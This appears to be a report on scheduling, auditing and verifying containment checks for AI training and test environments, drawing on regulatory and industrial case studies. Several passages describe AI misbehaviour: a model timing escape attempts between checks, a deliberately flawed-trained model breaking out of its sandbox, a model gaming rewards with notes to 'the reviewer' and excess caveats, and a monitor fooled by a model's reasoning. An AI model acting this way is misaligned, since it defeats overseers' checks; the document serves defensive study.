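Checking everything more often can be a poor use of inspectors. In an experiment separate from their Gujarat audit experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for a group of industrial plants. They required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, and the plants' compliance improved only slightly.

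The researchers think the extra visits were poorly targeted, because they turned up fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own inspections did. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but it might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the researchers' simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times more than the same number assigned at random. This figure comes from a model they fitted to the experiment, so it is less direct evidence than the small effect of the extra visits.

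The result may not fully apply to test ranges. A factory can save money by polluting, and an inspector's visit may change little unless the owner expects a penalty. Nobody gains from a forgotten internet route, and Marta can close it in minutes once Joel reports it. Extra checks should therefore achieve more in Range 4 than they did at the Indian plants, although targeting still matters.

Random inspections seem to have worked in American workplaces. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a conference paper on the US workplace-safety agency OSHA, found that randomly assigned inspections led to 9 per cent fewer serious injuries and illnesses over the following five years. The paper also estimates that OSHA could avert 66 per cent more injuries at the workplaces it inspects, at no extra cost, if it used machine learning to choose those where inspections would help most.

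A company can also target its checks too narrowly. Suppose it has 100 environments and can run 100 checks a month. Twenty of the environments change constantly and each fail twice a year, while the other 80 rarely change and each fail once in eight years. If the company checks every environment monthly, about two have an undetected failure at any moment. If it checks the riskier 20 every week, it can check the rest only twice a year, and the number with an undetected failure rises to nearly three.

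The best division lies in between, with the frequency of checks proportional to the square root of the failure rate. This keeps the number of open environments lowest because doubling the checks on one environment roughly halves the time it is open, so each further check reduces that time by less than the last. Here the riskier environments fail 16 times as often as the others, so Joel should check them four times as often, about every 12 days, and the others about every seven weeks. About 1.3 environments are then open at any moment. If the harm from a failure varies between environments, the company should multiply each failure rate by the expected harm before taking the square root.

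This only works if the company roughly knows the failure rates. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator targeted its visits well but still had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would lower emissions. AI companies probably know less about their boundaries, since they have fewer years of inspection records.

The company should therefore choose some environments at random from the full list. Researchers in both countries used random inspections to learn how well targeting worked. If Joel goes only where his managers expect trouble, nobody will find out whether those expectations are right. In the spring, Anthropic's security effort overlooked evaluations run by outside partners. A random draw could have sent someone to one of those environments, provided they were on the list.

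### Announced and unannounced checks

If Ruth's team knows that Joel checks every Monday, an engineer who keeps a convenient route open can close it on Sunday night and reopen it on Tuesday, and the record would show a pass every week. Advance notice matters less for honest mistakes, because nobody hides a route they have forgotten. The notice may even remind the engineer to close it.

Unannounced checks make it harder to hide a known shortcut. When the IAEA plans its work in a country, it considers whether it can inspect at short notice and on random dates. In Gujarat, surprise back-checks were among the rules that made auditors more honest.

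But irregular timing makes some gaps between checks very long, which leaves more environments open. Among the 100 environments that each fail once in two years, a check on the same day every month leaves about 2.1 open at any moment. Checks at completely random times, still averaging one a month, leave about 4 open. A company can avoid most of this increase by checking every environment once each calendar month, on a randomly chosen day, which leaves about 2.4 open. Ruth's team still can't predict the day, although once Joel has come, it knows he won't return until the next month. Occasional second visits would remove that certainty.

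Joel should keep the dates of his checks somewhere the models can't read them. In AISI's experiment, an agent learned a good deal about the institute from inside a restricted environment. A model that could find the schedule might time its escape attempts to fall between checks.

Some steps work better with notice. Marta needs time to ask people why they have access, and an unexpected attack on the sandbox could ruin a run that has already taken 30 hours. The duty engineer shouldn't know the time of the alarm test in advance, because a quick answer would be weak evidence if she were expecting the alarm. Somebody outside Ruth's team should know the time, so that once the engineer has answered and shown she can stop a run, they can tell her it was a test before she shuts down the other runs.

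## When a check is overdue

Range 4's schedule depends on Joel having time for it. If he is ill one Monday, a colleague can do the check on Tuesday. The problem is harder when a company creates environments faster than its staff can check them, because then every check is late and nobody in particular is at fault.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose Joel's group vets each new environment before its first use and can complete ten a week. If twelve arrive each week, the backlog grows by two a week. After a year, about 104 environments are waiting, and a new arrival waits more than ten weeks to be vetted.

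Long waits begin well before that point. Environments arrive irregularly, some take much longer to check than others, and the group can't save the spare hours of a quiet week for a busy one. In the simplest model of a queue, where arrivals and checking times both vary at random, the average time from arrival to a finished check is:

1/(*c* − *a*) weeks

Here *c* is the number of environments the group can check in a week and *a* is the number that arrive. With *c* at ten, the results are:

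| Arrivals a week | Average time until vetted | Average number in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 working day | 1 |
| 8 | 2.5 working days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |
| 10 or more | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |

A group that is busy 95 per cent of the time can be understaffed, though its manager may think otherwise. At 9.5 arrivals a week, adding enough staff to complete one more check a week would cut the average time from arrival to completion from two weeks to a little over three working days.

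Failed checks add work, because a repaired environment needs checking again. If 9.5 new environments arrive each week and one check in ten fails, the group has to do about 10.6 checks a week. It can only do ten, so the queue grows without limit, even though it looked stable when only new arrivals were counted.

Repeat checks on existing environments fall behind less visibly. If the company has 70 environments due for a weekly check and the group can do only 50 checks a week, Joel can still visit each one, but only about every ten days, and everyone still calls it the weekly check. Boundaries that fail then stay open about 40 per cent longer on average, without anyone having decided to accept the delay.

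Deadlines make this worse. If Joel skips a check to repair a network that Ruth's team needs by Friday, the team notices the repair, but probably nobody notices the missed check. So Ruth asks for another week, which is reasonable by itself. For an environment that fails once in two years, an extra week adds about a 1 per cent chance that the boundary opens. But if managers grant an extra week to 100 such environments, the chance that at least one opens is about 62 per cent. Managers who decide the requests one at a time won't see this combined risk unless someone counts the extensions.

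### Anthropic's freeze in April 2026

Anthropic faced this problem with its reinforcement learning environments. It mainly wanted to know whether a model could cheat on the tasks, which is a broader question than containment, but the checks also had to catch misconfigurations.

Anthropic had been building tools to monitor what models learn in training since Claude Sonnet 3.7, which tended to reward hack, meaning it collected the reward without doing the task. The company noticed this only late in that model's training. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training runs. By spring 2026, however, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. The software could flag suspect environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and faults began to appear faster than staff could filter or fix them.

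Anthropic also found that some of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Staff traced the error to several misconfigurations in the software behind the environments, and found other problems that had built up in messy code.

In April the company froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Staff overhauled the software, wrote a specification that every reward and environment must now meet, and rebuilt the entire review process. They flagged more than 10 per cent of the production mix for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Those environments went back into use only after they were repaired and recertified.

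A freeze gives the checkers time to catch up because changes stop arriving. In the example above, four weeks without arrivals would let Joel's group clear 40 of the 104 waiting environments. If arrivals then resumed at twelve a week, the backlog would return to 104 in 20 weeks. The new specification and review process therefore probably matter more than the month-long freeze. Anthropic gave no figures for arrivals or vetting capacity, so outsiders can't tell whether its vetting can now keep up. It concedes that some flawed environments still get past its checks.

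Anthropic also tested what bad environments can do to a model by deliberately training one on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave as much in the same simulations. Because the company picked the 80 environments for their faults, the experiment is closer to a worst case than to an estimate of the backlog's effect.

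### A postponed inspection at Davis-Besse

The nuclear industry has a well-documented case of a regulator allowing a late inspection. In 2001, cracks turned up at a South Carolina plant in tubes that pass through the reactor head, the thick steel cap on the vessel that holds the fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or justify waiting.

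The inspection required a shutdown. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant stopped for refuelling at the end of March 2002. The company told the NRC that stopping earlier could be costly and cause power shortages, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*.

The fullest account of the decision is *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In September 2001, NRC staff judged that the plant would meet only one of five safety principles if it ran past December without an inspection. In November they drafted a shutdown order. FirstEnergy then offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler until then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling in an accident. The NRC accepted within days, although one of its officials regarded the measures as "window dressing".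 It learned only after approving the delay that the operator would also have regular duties.

On 7 March 2002, with the plant shut down, FirstEnergy found a pineapple-sized cavity in the reactor head. Acid in the cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through the six-inch steel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The lining was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure and had begun to bulge. If it had given way and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

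GAO thought the cavity had probably taken several years to form, so an inspection in December would very likely have found most of the damage. The seven-week delay did not cause the cavity, but it kept the reactor running longer on a weakened head.

GAO could not judge whether the decision had been reasonable, because the NRC had not documented its deliberations and had sent FirstEnergy its reasons a year late. The NRC had estimated that the cracks added about a 1 in 200,000 chance of core damage over the seven weeks. Under its guidance on relaxing a plant's technical requirements, anything above 1 in 2 million was unacceptable. NRC officials answered that the situation was temporary and that they had accepted higher risks elsewhere. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low because it left out corrosion.

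The NRC's own Inspector General went further and concluded that the NRC had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy expense. The commission's chairman, Meserve (2003), disputed this in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He rejected four of the Inspector General's five findings and accepted part of the fifth, agreeing that staff should have documented their reasons sooner. He argued that staff had not known of the corrosion, and that the cracks were no worse than they had predicted. GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to settle whether cost had driven the decision.

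They also disagreed about the burden of proof. The Inspector General thought the NRC had informally begun to require absolute proof of danger before it would shut a plant, which Meserve denied. According to GAO, the NRC believed it needed proof of a leak to order a shutdown, but it could get that proof only by shutting the plant down and inspecting it. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* states that the agency would have required a shutdown if it had known of the leak. A company that lets Range 4 run because nobody has shown that its boundary is open has the same problem, since Joel's overdue check is how it would find out.

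Davis-Besse also had a much longer delay. In 1992 its managers cancelled a modification that would have improved access to the structure around the reactor head. Staff proposed it again in 1994, and the company approved funding in 1998 and scheduled the work for 2002. Nobody had refused the job outright since 1992, but the company then postponed it to 2004, twelve years after the cancellation. By the time the NRC asked, every other plant of that design had made the change. The NRC does not claim that better access would have exposed the corrosion sooner.

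### Overdue maintenance on the Deepwater Horizon

Work continued on the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, without a comparable decision to allow the delay. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of the well the rig was drilling and exploded, killing 11 people. The rig sank two days later.

The last defence against such an accident is a blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to seal the well. The rig's owner, Transocean, was supposed to give it a major inspection every three to five years. According to the *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) by BOEMRE, the federal offshore regulator, senior supervisors on the rig knew this inspection was overdue. Some of the preventer's parts had been due for inspection in 2005, but investigators never received any record of it. Transocean planned to replace or rebuild those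 parts in a shipyard in early 2011.

Transocean's tracking system automatically flagged parts due for maintenance but did not effectively track the work on each part. Instead of following the calendar, managers relied on "condition-based" maintenance, which meant watching for changes in pressure or reaction time and repairing what seemed to need it. One superintendent defended this approach, testifying that crews had taken blowout preventers apart and found nothing wrong, and that dismantling sound equipment could introduce new faults.

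This argument is fair for some equipment, but it depends on being able to measure the equipment's condition. The crew had no way to monitor the batteries in the preventer's control units. After the accident, forensic examiners found one battery with too little charge to operate a valve. They also found no record that anyone had checked the batteries during an acceptance test in June 2009. The regulator's panel cautioned that the control unit might have operated some time after the crew lost control of the well, so its state when recovered wasn't conclusive.

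Other work was overdue too. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes audits in September 2009 and April 2010 that found poorly maintained safety equipment. Some electrical equipment in areas where gas could collect was "severely corroded", and such equipment may have ignited the explosion. Nobody had done a survey of the rig's weight that was due every five years, yet the American Bureau of Shipping, which inspected the rig for the Marshall Islands, its flag state, had issued its safety certificate. On the day of the accident, executives were on board to congratulate the crew on its safety record, and all the rig's required certificates were valid.

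None of this establishes that the late inspection caused the disaster. BOEMRE's panel named the failure of a cement barrier in the well as a central cause. gCaptain's *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* reports that investigators blamed the preventer's failure on a design flaw, not poor maintenance. An investigation covered by PBS also did not find Transocean's maintenance of the preventer lacking, though it faulted the company's training. If the design was at fault, the preventer might have passed an on-time inspection. The Coast Guard could not determine exactly why the rig lost stability and sank, so the effect of the missing survey is also unknown.

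The US government still tightened the checks. On 2 June 2010, the Interior Secretary told the regulator to adopt the recommendations of a new safety review, including immediate recertification of subsea blowout preventers (Federal Register, 2010).

### Stop, waive or carry on

A company can write one of three rules for what happens at Range 4 when a check is overdue: the work stops automatically, continues under a time-limited waiver signed by someone outside the operating team, or continues without a waiver.

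With an automatic stop, the scheduling software won't start a run if Joel's signature has expired, so nobody has to remember to block the run or confront Ruth at six on a Friday evening. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving alerts works similarly. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's monitoring tools automatically trigger a pause when the time runs out.

An automatic stop also means that if 104 environments are waiting for a check, they sit idle, whereas under a rule to carry on, all 104 might be running unchecked. Idle environments are expensive, but the expense falls on the teams that want to use them, which gives those teams a reason to ask for more checkers.

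The main objection is that an automatic stop gives Joel a strong reason to sign without checking. Suppose three environments expire at midnight, each needs an hour's work, and he has one hour left. If he signs for all three, every team keeps working and probably nobody finds out, but if he is honest, he stops two of them and has to explain why. The busier his group is, the more often he faces this choice, so an automatic stop works badly in a company that hasn't given its checkers enough capacity. Stops can also waste work, or lead managers to build an override that everyone then uses.

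Several things reduce the pressure. Marta can get a warning three days before a signature expires. The software can reject a signature that arrives without the raw test output. The rule can block new runs but let a current run finish within a fixed number of hours, provided the monitor is working. Letting Joel ask for more time also helps, because he is less likely to invent a result if he can admit that he doesn't have one.

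A waiver provides that. It suits cases where stopping is itself harmful or where the missing step is minor, such as an access review awaiting one manager's reply. It also records who decided. But waivers are easy to repeat, and the person signing often knows only what the operator has told them. The NRC's decision on Davis-Besse had the right form, with an outside body, an end date and measures to reduce the risk in the meantime. It still went badly because the NRC kept no proper record and misunderstood one of the measures it was relying on.

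A waiver for Range 4 should therefore state which test is missing, why, what replaces it for now, and when the waiver ends. Someone should confirm the replacement is in place before work continues. Ruth should have to give evidence that the boundary is closed, such as that morning's automatic connection test, and the signer should be able to refuse the waiver without evidence that it is open. A second extension should need approval from someone more senior than the person who signed the first, and a third should require a visit from Ines.

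Carrying on by default takes no effort, and it is tolerable where lateness hardly matters. Nobody should stop a 30-hour run because Joel is a day late in updating the deputies' telephone numbers. It also avoids rushed checks, which can cause damage when they involve taking something apart. But the delay has no end date and nobody has to justify it, as with the blowout preventer.

The choice can differ by check. The connection test takes minutes, so there is little excuse for missing it, and an automatic stop is right. An automatic stop is also right for vetting before an environment's first use, because nobody has evidence yet that its boundaries work. The weekly comparison of settings and the access review can have a waiver of a few days. Testing the sandbox by having a model attack it takes much longer to arrange, so a model that has already passed once could have a waiver of a week or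 two, but not a new model. Work can continue by default when the only thing overdue is paperwork that no boundary depends on.

### What the custodian and the board should see

Marta needs a weekly list of every overdue check on her boundaries. The board needs a much shorter report, but it should include enough to show whether the company is falling behind. For a company with 100 environments, the October report might look like this:

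| Indicator | October |
|---|---|
| Checks overdue, counted from the original due date | 14 |
| Of these, environments stopped / running under a waiver | 5 / 9 |
| Age of the oldest overdue check | 83 days |
| Waivers extended more than once | 4 |
| Who granted the nine waivers | Head of network security, 6; director of research, 3 |
| New environments submitted / vetted this month | 46 / 40 |

The original due date matters because a late check with an extension would otherwise look on time. If the company counted from the latest agreed date, the nine checks under waivers would not be counted as overdue, and the board would read that only five were.

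The report states how late the most overdue check is, because an average can hide it. If one check is 83 days late and ten others are each two days late, the average is about nine days, and it falls further as more checks become slightly late.

Repeat extensions help show whether a check is late because of a temporary staff shortage or because nobody intends to do it. Each of the four repeat extensions in October is worth questioning, starting with what has changed since the previous extension.

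The last line gives the earliest warning. Joel's group vetted 40 environments in a month while 46 arrived, so the queue grew by six. It will keep growing unless the company adds checkers or slows arrivals. A board that sees this in October can act before the company needs a freeze.

The director of research is Ruth's boss and wants her results, so the three waivers from that office didn't come from outside the operating team. The directors should have someone independent review those waivers that week, and should find out why the system accepted that signature.

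## Telling a real check from a signature

The board's October report counts a check as done once Joel has signed for it. But he can sign on time without finding out whether the boundary holds, for any of four reasons. He may want to please a client. Faults may be so rare, or his day so long, that his attention drops. He may be able to answer the form's questions from paperwork. Or whoever reviews an alarm may wrongly dismiss it as false.

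### A dam that outside engineers declared stable

On 25 January 2019, a dam at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed, four months after the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had declared it stable. The dam held back tailings, the wet waste left over from processing ore. *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) describes a sudden failure and a mudflow that travelled rapidly downstream. The collapse killed 270 people, or 272 by counts that include two unborn children.

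In Brazil, a specialised auditor must issue such a declaration for each dam twice a year, and a dam without one must stop operating, according to iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). This automatic stop, like the one proposed for Range 4's connection test, gave the mine's owner, Vale, a strong reason to want a signature.

The audit behind the declaration had found little margin. Engineers express a dam's stability as a factor of safety, the strength holding the slope up divided by the load pushing it down. A slope with a factor of 1 is about to fail. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) gives TÜV SÜD's result as 1.09 for undrained conditions, in which water can't escape from the material quickly enough. If the engineers had overestimated the dam's strength by 9 per cent, the true factor was 1.

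The auditors had poor data for a calculation that close. It depended on readings of the water pressure inside the dam, which the summary describes as unreliable. None of the inclinometers, which measure ground movement, was installed correctly, and some readings had no record of which instrument produced them. The analysis also showed that if the tailings liquefied, or suddenly began to flow, the entire dam would fail at once. The auditors had no information on what might trigger liquefaction.

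More than 1,400 relatives and survivors and two municipalities are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for about 600 million euros. According to Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026), they accuse the company of using safety standards lower than international ones. TÜV SÜD answers that its declarations followed the applicable law and technical standards, that the dam was stable when it issued them, and that a government inspection in November 2018 found no safety problem.

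Investigators blame pressure from the client. State prosecutors in Brazil allege that the declaration was false. iG reports that emails from May 2018 suggest TÜV SÜD staff in Brazil and a manager in Germany knew the dam was unstable and gave in to Vale. Internal documents in the Munich case indicate that employees had warned of losing Vale's contracts if TÜV SÜD refused to certify. A case record at NYU includes the allegation that Vale removed auditors who threatened its ability to get the declarations. The US financial regulator, the SEC (2022), charged Vale with manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates. Vale agreed in March 2023 to pay $55.9 million to settle the charges.

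Much of this remains unproven. Deutschlandfunk's *Brasilien* (2026) reports that 16 former employees of Vale and the TÜV SÜD subsidiary went on trial in Brazil in February 2026 and deny the charges. Costa's *Brumadinho* (2026) reports that in June a higher court was considering requests that could void the criminal case. The Munich court will probably rule in 2027.

Whatever the courts decide, the declaration left out most of what the auditors knew. TÜV SÜD itself points to the "very comprehensive" report that accompanied the declaration. Anyone who saw only the word "stable" would not have known about the unreliable readings. Joel's record for Range 4 has a "not tested" row for this reason, and he should add a row for doubtful measurements. That row should stay with his signature when Marta reports the result to her director.

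The Gujarat experiment suggests that a company can reduce client pressure on verifiers by changing who picks and pays them. The company should also record when and why it replaces a verifier. If Ruth's department asks for a new verifier a week after Joel fails a range, Ines should hear about it.

### Rare faults and tired inspectors

Verifiers with no client to please can still miss faults because they rarely see any. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which people looked for a tool in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. They were also much quicker to answer that there was no tool when tools were rare.

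Searchers may miss even rarer targets more often. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

Break-ins were even rarer in Irregular's tests, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that rate, a person reading 50 transcripts a day would come across a break-in about once every 200 working days. Irregular considers manual review insufficient but still necessary, and is significantly expanding it.

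These experiments used pictures that people could search in seconds, so the percentages may not carry over to transcripts with hundreds of turns. They don't apply to the script that tests Range 4's connections, because it doesn't depend on a person's attention. They are most relevant to the checks Joel does by reading, such as comparing settings files and going through lists of accounts.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis covering 29 publications, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) find that people consistently want stronger evidence before they report a target when targets are rare. They don't seem to become worse at telling a target from its surroundings. Radiologists and airport security officers show the same pattern as novices. In several of the experiments, the effect was stronger when people learned after each search whether they had been right,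 perhaps because they kept hearing that "nothing there" was the correct answer.

Long days have a smaller but measurable effect. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) analysed thousands of food-safety inspections of restaurants and similar businesses. Inspectors cited 3.15 per cent fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day. At that rate, the fifth inspection would produce about 12 per cent fewer citations than the first. Inspectors also cited 5.07 per cent fewer violations when an inspection risked running past the end of the normal working day. A further analysis indicated that inspectors were not simply leaving the cleaner places until later.

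Inspectors also cited 1.51 per cent more violations at a business for each additional violation they had cited at the previous one. The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, estimates that inspectors would detect 11 per cent more violations if this carry-over effect were twice as strong and the daily schedule had no effect.

In Range 4, Joel should therefore compare the settings files and review access in the morning, and leave the mostly automated steps until later. If his group has eight ranges to check in a day, it should vary the order so that the same range isn't always checked last, when the inspector is tired.

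### Forms that a document can satisfy

Even an alert verifier learns little if the form has the wrong questions. The mine at Brumadinho could keep operating as long as it had a signed declaration, and the declaration did not show that data were missing. The Deepwater Horizon's certificates were valid on the day it exploded, even though its weight survey was missing.

The same thing could happen in Range 4. The range has an approved network policy, a monitor and a signed access list, so Joel can truthfully answer yes to three questions while the engineer's route to the internet is open.

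| Joel can answer from a document | Joel has to test something |
|---|---|
| Does the range have an approved network policy? | What happened today when each machine tried to reach an outside address? |
| Does the range have a monitor? | How long after a forbidden attempt did the duty engineer answer? |
| Has Marta signed the access list? | Which accounts can change the firewall today, and why does each need to? |

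Before the company adopts a form, Ines can test it on an imaginary fault. She supposes that an engineer opened a route on Wednesday and checks whether that would change any of the answers. If it wouldn't, the form doesn't test that boundary.

Questions about documents are still useful, because Joel can't compare live settings with the approved ones if nobody has approved any. But a score that combines both kinds of question can hide a failure. A range that passes 19 questions about paperwork and fails the connection test would score 95 per cent, so the connection test should have its own result.

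### Alarms that reviewers dismiss

At Anthropic, some faulty training environments stayed in use too long because reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives. The company hasn't published how many.

A reviewer could easily get into the habit of dismissing flags unread. Suppose a monitor examines 1,000 environments, of which 20 are faulty. It flags 18 of the faulty ones, but also 98 of the 980 sound ones. Only about 16 per cent of its 116 flags are correct, so a reviewer who dismisses them all unread will be right about 84 per cent of the time.

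False alarms may not be the whole explanation in Anthropic's case. The April freeze revealed problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, so real faults can't have been very rare. Dismissing a flag is also quicker than repairing an environment, which matters when flags pile up, as they did that spring.

Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It also expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make its monitors more precise. The owners are well placed to explain why a flag is wrong, but they also benefit when it goes away, so someone else should approve any change that silences a monitor.

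In Range 4, dismissing a flag should require as much evidence as a pass. The reviewer should record something like "the address belongs to our own software server, confirmed by test at 11:20", not just "false positive". A second reviewer should then recheck a random sample of the dismissed flags. If five of 100 dismissed flags were real, rechecking 20 gives about a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

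### How to plant a fault

The surest way to find out whether Joel notices faults is to plant one. Airports already test their screeners this way. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a false image of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray picture of a real bag (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard have to retrain.

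A false hole in a network might do harm, unlike a false image of a gun, so Ines starts by choosing a fault that resembles a real one but leads nowhere useful. She could open a route to a single company-owned server that holds no data and passes nothing on. She could also leave behind a password that opens no account, or add a line to the settings that differs from the approved version but has no effect.

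Next she decides where to plant the fault. No model should be running in the range, because a capable one might find even a harmless opening and learn from it. If Range 4 is never idle, she can use an identical copy. The scheduling software should block new runs until she has removed the fault. She also schedules its automatic removal, in case she is ill that day.

Only Ines and the company's head of security, who can remove the fault if she can't, should know the details. They write down what the fault is, where it is and when it must be removed, and keep the note where neither Joel nor any AI agent can read it. Joel, Ruth and Marta should know that the company plants faults, but not when. If someone reports this one, the head of security lets the first steps of the response go ahead, then explains that it was planted. Until then, everyone has to treat the fault as real, because otherwise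 a real open route could be mistaken for one Ines planted.

Afterwards Ines removes the fault, compares the settings with the approved version, and has a colleague confirm that the route is closed. Without that last step, her test could leave behind the problem it imitated. If Joel missed the fault, she finds out whether the script, the list of machines or his inattention caused the miss. Then someone redoes any other checks he did the same way.

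Seeded faults may also make verifiers more alert. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10 per cent of the ordinary trials, and the students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 extra trials with known answers and told them the result of each. When there were two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often each appeared in the extra trials. If Ines plants only open routes, Joel may not get better at spotting leftover passwords.

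The evidence on this second use is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt to reduce misses of rare targets with seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not help screeners detect more than having two people screen each image. The main reason to seed faults in a test range is therefore measurement.

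### How much ten out of ten proves

Suppose Joel finds all ten of the faults that Ines plants over a year. If his true detection rate is *p* and each fault is an independent test, the chance of finding *n* out of *n* is *p*ⁿ. The lowest rate that Ines can't rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the one at which a perfect score would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten faults this gives 0.74, so ten successes show only that Joel finds at least about 74 per cent of faults, though his true rate may be much higher.

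| Faults found, with none missed | Detection rate shown at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

To show a rate of 95 per cent he needs 59 out of 59. If he misses one, he needs 92 out of 93.

A monthly test that finds 95 per cent of failures leaves far fewer environments open than one that finds 80 per cent, but ten faults are too few to distinguish them reliably. A verifier who finds 80 per cent would still find all ten about one time in nine, and one who finds 95 per cent would miss at least one about 40 per cent of the time.

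At one seeded fault a month, Joel would take almost five years to reach 59. Ines can reach 59 in a year by testing five verifiers, but she learns their average rate, not Joel's. The faults also have to differ. If Joel's script checks the firewall but not a second network connection, 59 firewall faults will never expose the gap. Ines should base her faults on ones that other people found by accident, because those she invents may be easier to catch.

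She can also use the results to estimate how many real faults remain. If Joel finds eight of ten seeded faults and four real ones, he catches roughly 80 per cent of faults, so there were probably about five real ones and he missed one. With numbers this small the estimate is crude, and it assumes that the real faults were as easy to find as the seeded ones.

### Warning signs in the records

Ines can't plant faults everywhere, so she also reads the records for signs that someone signed for a check without really doing it. Most of these signs can have an innocent explanation.

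| Sign | Innocent explanation | What Ines can compare |
|---|---|---|
| No failures, ever | Few environments, or a short record | The number of failures expected at the usual rate |
| Identical wording every week | A script or template wrote the text | Details that ought to change, such as the number of accounts |
| Implausibly short checks | Software tested all the machines at once | The time needed for steps that involve people |
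| Results just inside the limit | Staff work to the limit because they know it | Telephone or server logs, or a back-check |
| Many signatures within minutes | Joel tested all day and signed in the evening | The times on the raw test output |

A record without failures is more suspicious the more environments it covers. If an environment fails on average once every two years, it has about a 61 per cent chance of getting through a year without a failure. For ten such environments, the chance that none fails is below 1 per cent. A hundred should have about 50 failures a year, so if the record shows none, the verifiers are missing failures or not reporting them.

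Short checks need similar care. A two-minute entry for the connection test is normal because all forty machines can run it together, but a four-minute access review of 31 accounts is not normal, since it gives the reviewer less than eight seconds per account to ask why that person needs access.

Results close to a limit are harder to judge. Suppose the duty engineer has ten minutes to answer an alarm and her recorded times are nearly always between nine and ten. She may be finishing what she is doing before she picks up, or Joel may be repeating the test until she passes or writing down nine minutes when she took 14. In Gujarat, suspicious clusters of readings just below the pollution limit came from false reports, but only independent measurements could show it. Here the telephone system's log would settle the question.

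Ines should also sort the findings by time of day. If Joel regularly reports fewer problems in the afternoon than in the morning, he may be tired, or he may visit the simpler ranges last. Reversing the order of his visits for a month would help her tell which.

These signs are best used to decide which ranges get a back-check or a seeded fault, because none of them proves that anyone cheated. If managers treat them as a score, a verifier who knows that a perfect record looks suspicious can add a trivial failure every few weeks.

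### What automated verifiers can and can't fix

Software removes some of the causes of empty checks. It checks the fortieth machine as carefully as the first and can test every environment every day. It can also examine changes that nobody would have thought to report to Joel. Anthropic automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect.

AI models can also do some of the review work, such as reading transcripts, comparing settings files and looking for odd permissions. But people may still have to judge what the models flag, and Anthropic's reviews fell behind at that step in the spring.

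Automating a check doesn't correct a wrong specification. If the allowlist were as broad as the one in the Kimi K3 test, software that compared the live settings with it every hour would pass the range every time, and each pass would make people more confident in a boundary that was too wide.

Automated verifiers can also share blind spots, so three copies of one model may all miss the same thing and wrongly agree that a configuration is closed. The problem is worse if the verifier closely resembles the model inside the range, because both may accept the same faulty argument. One of Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. A simple connection test is a good complement to an AI verifier because it doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning.

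A model can also learn to produce reports that merely look careful. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. It had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It also piled on disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. An AI verifier with the same habit could write a thorough and modest account of a check that found nothing, so Ines should judge it by the faults it finds.

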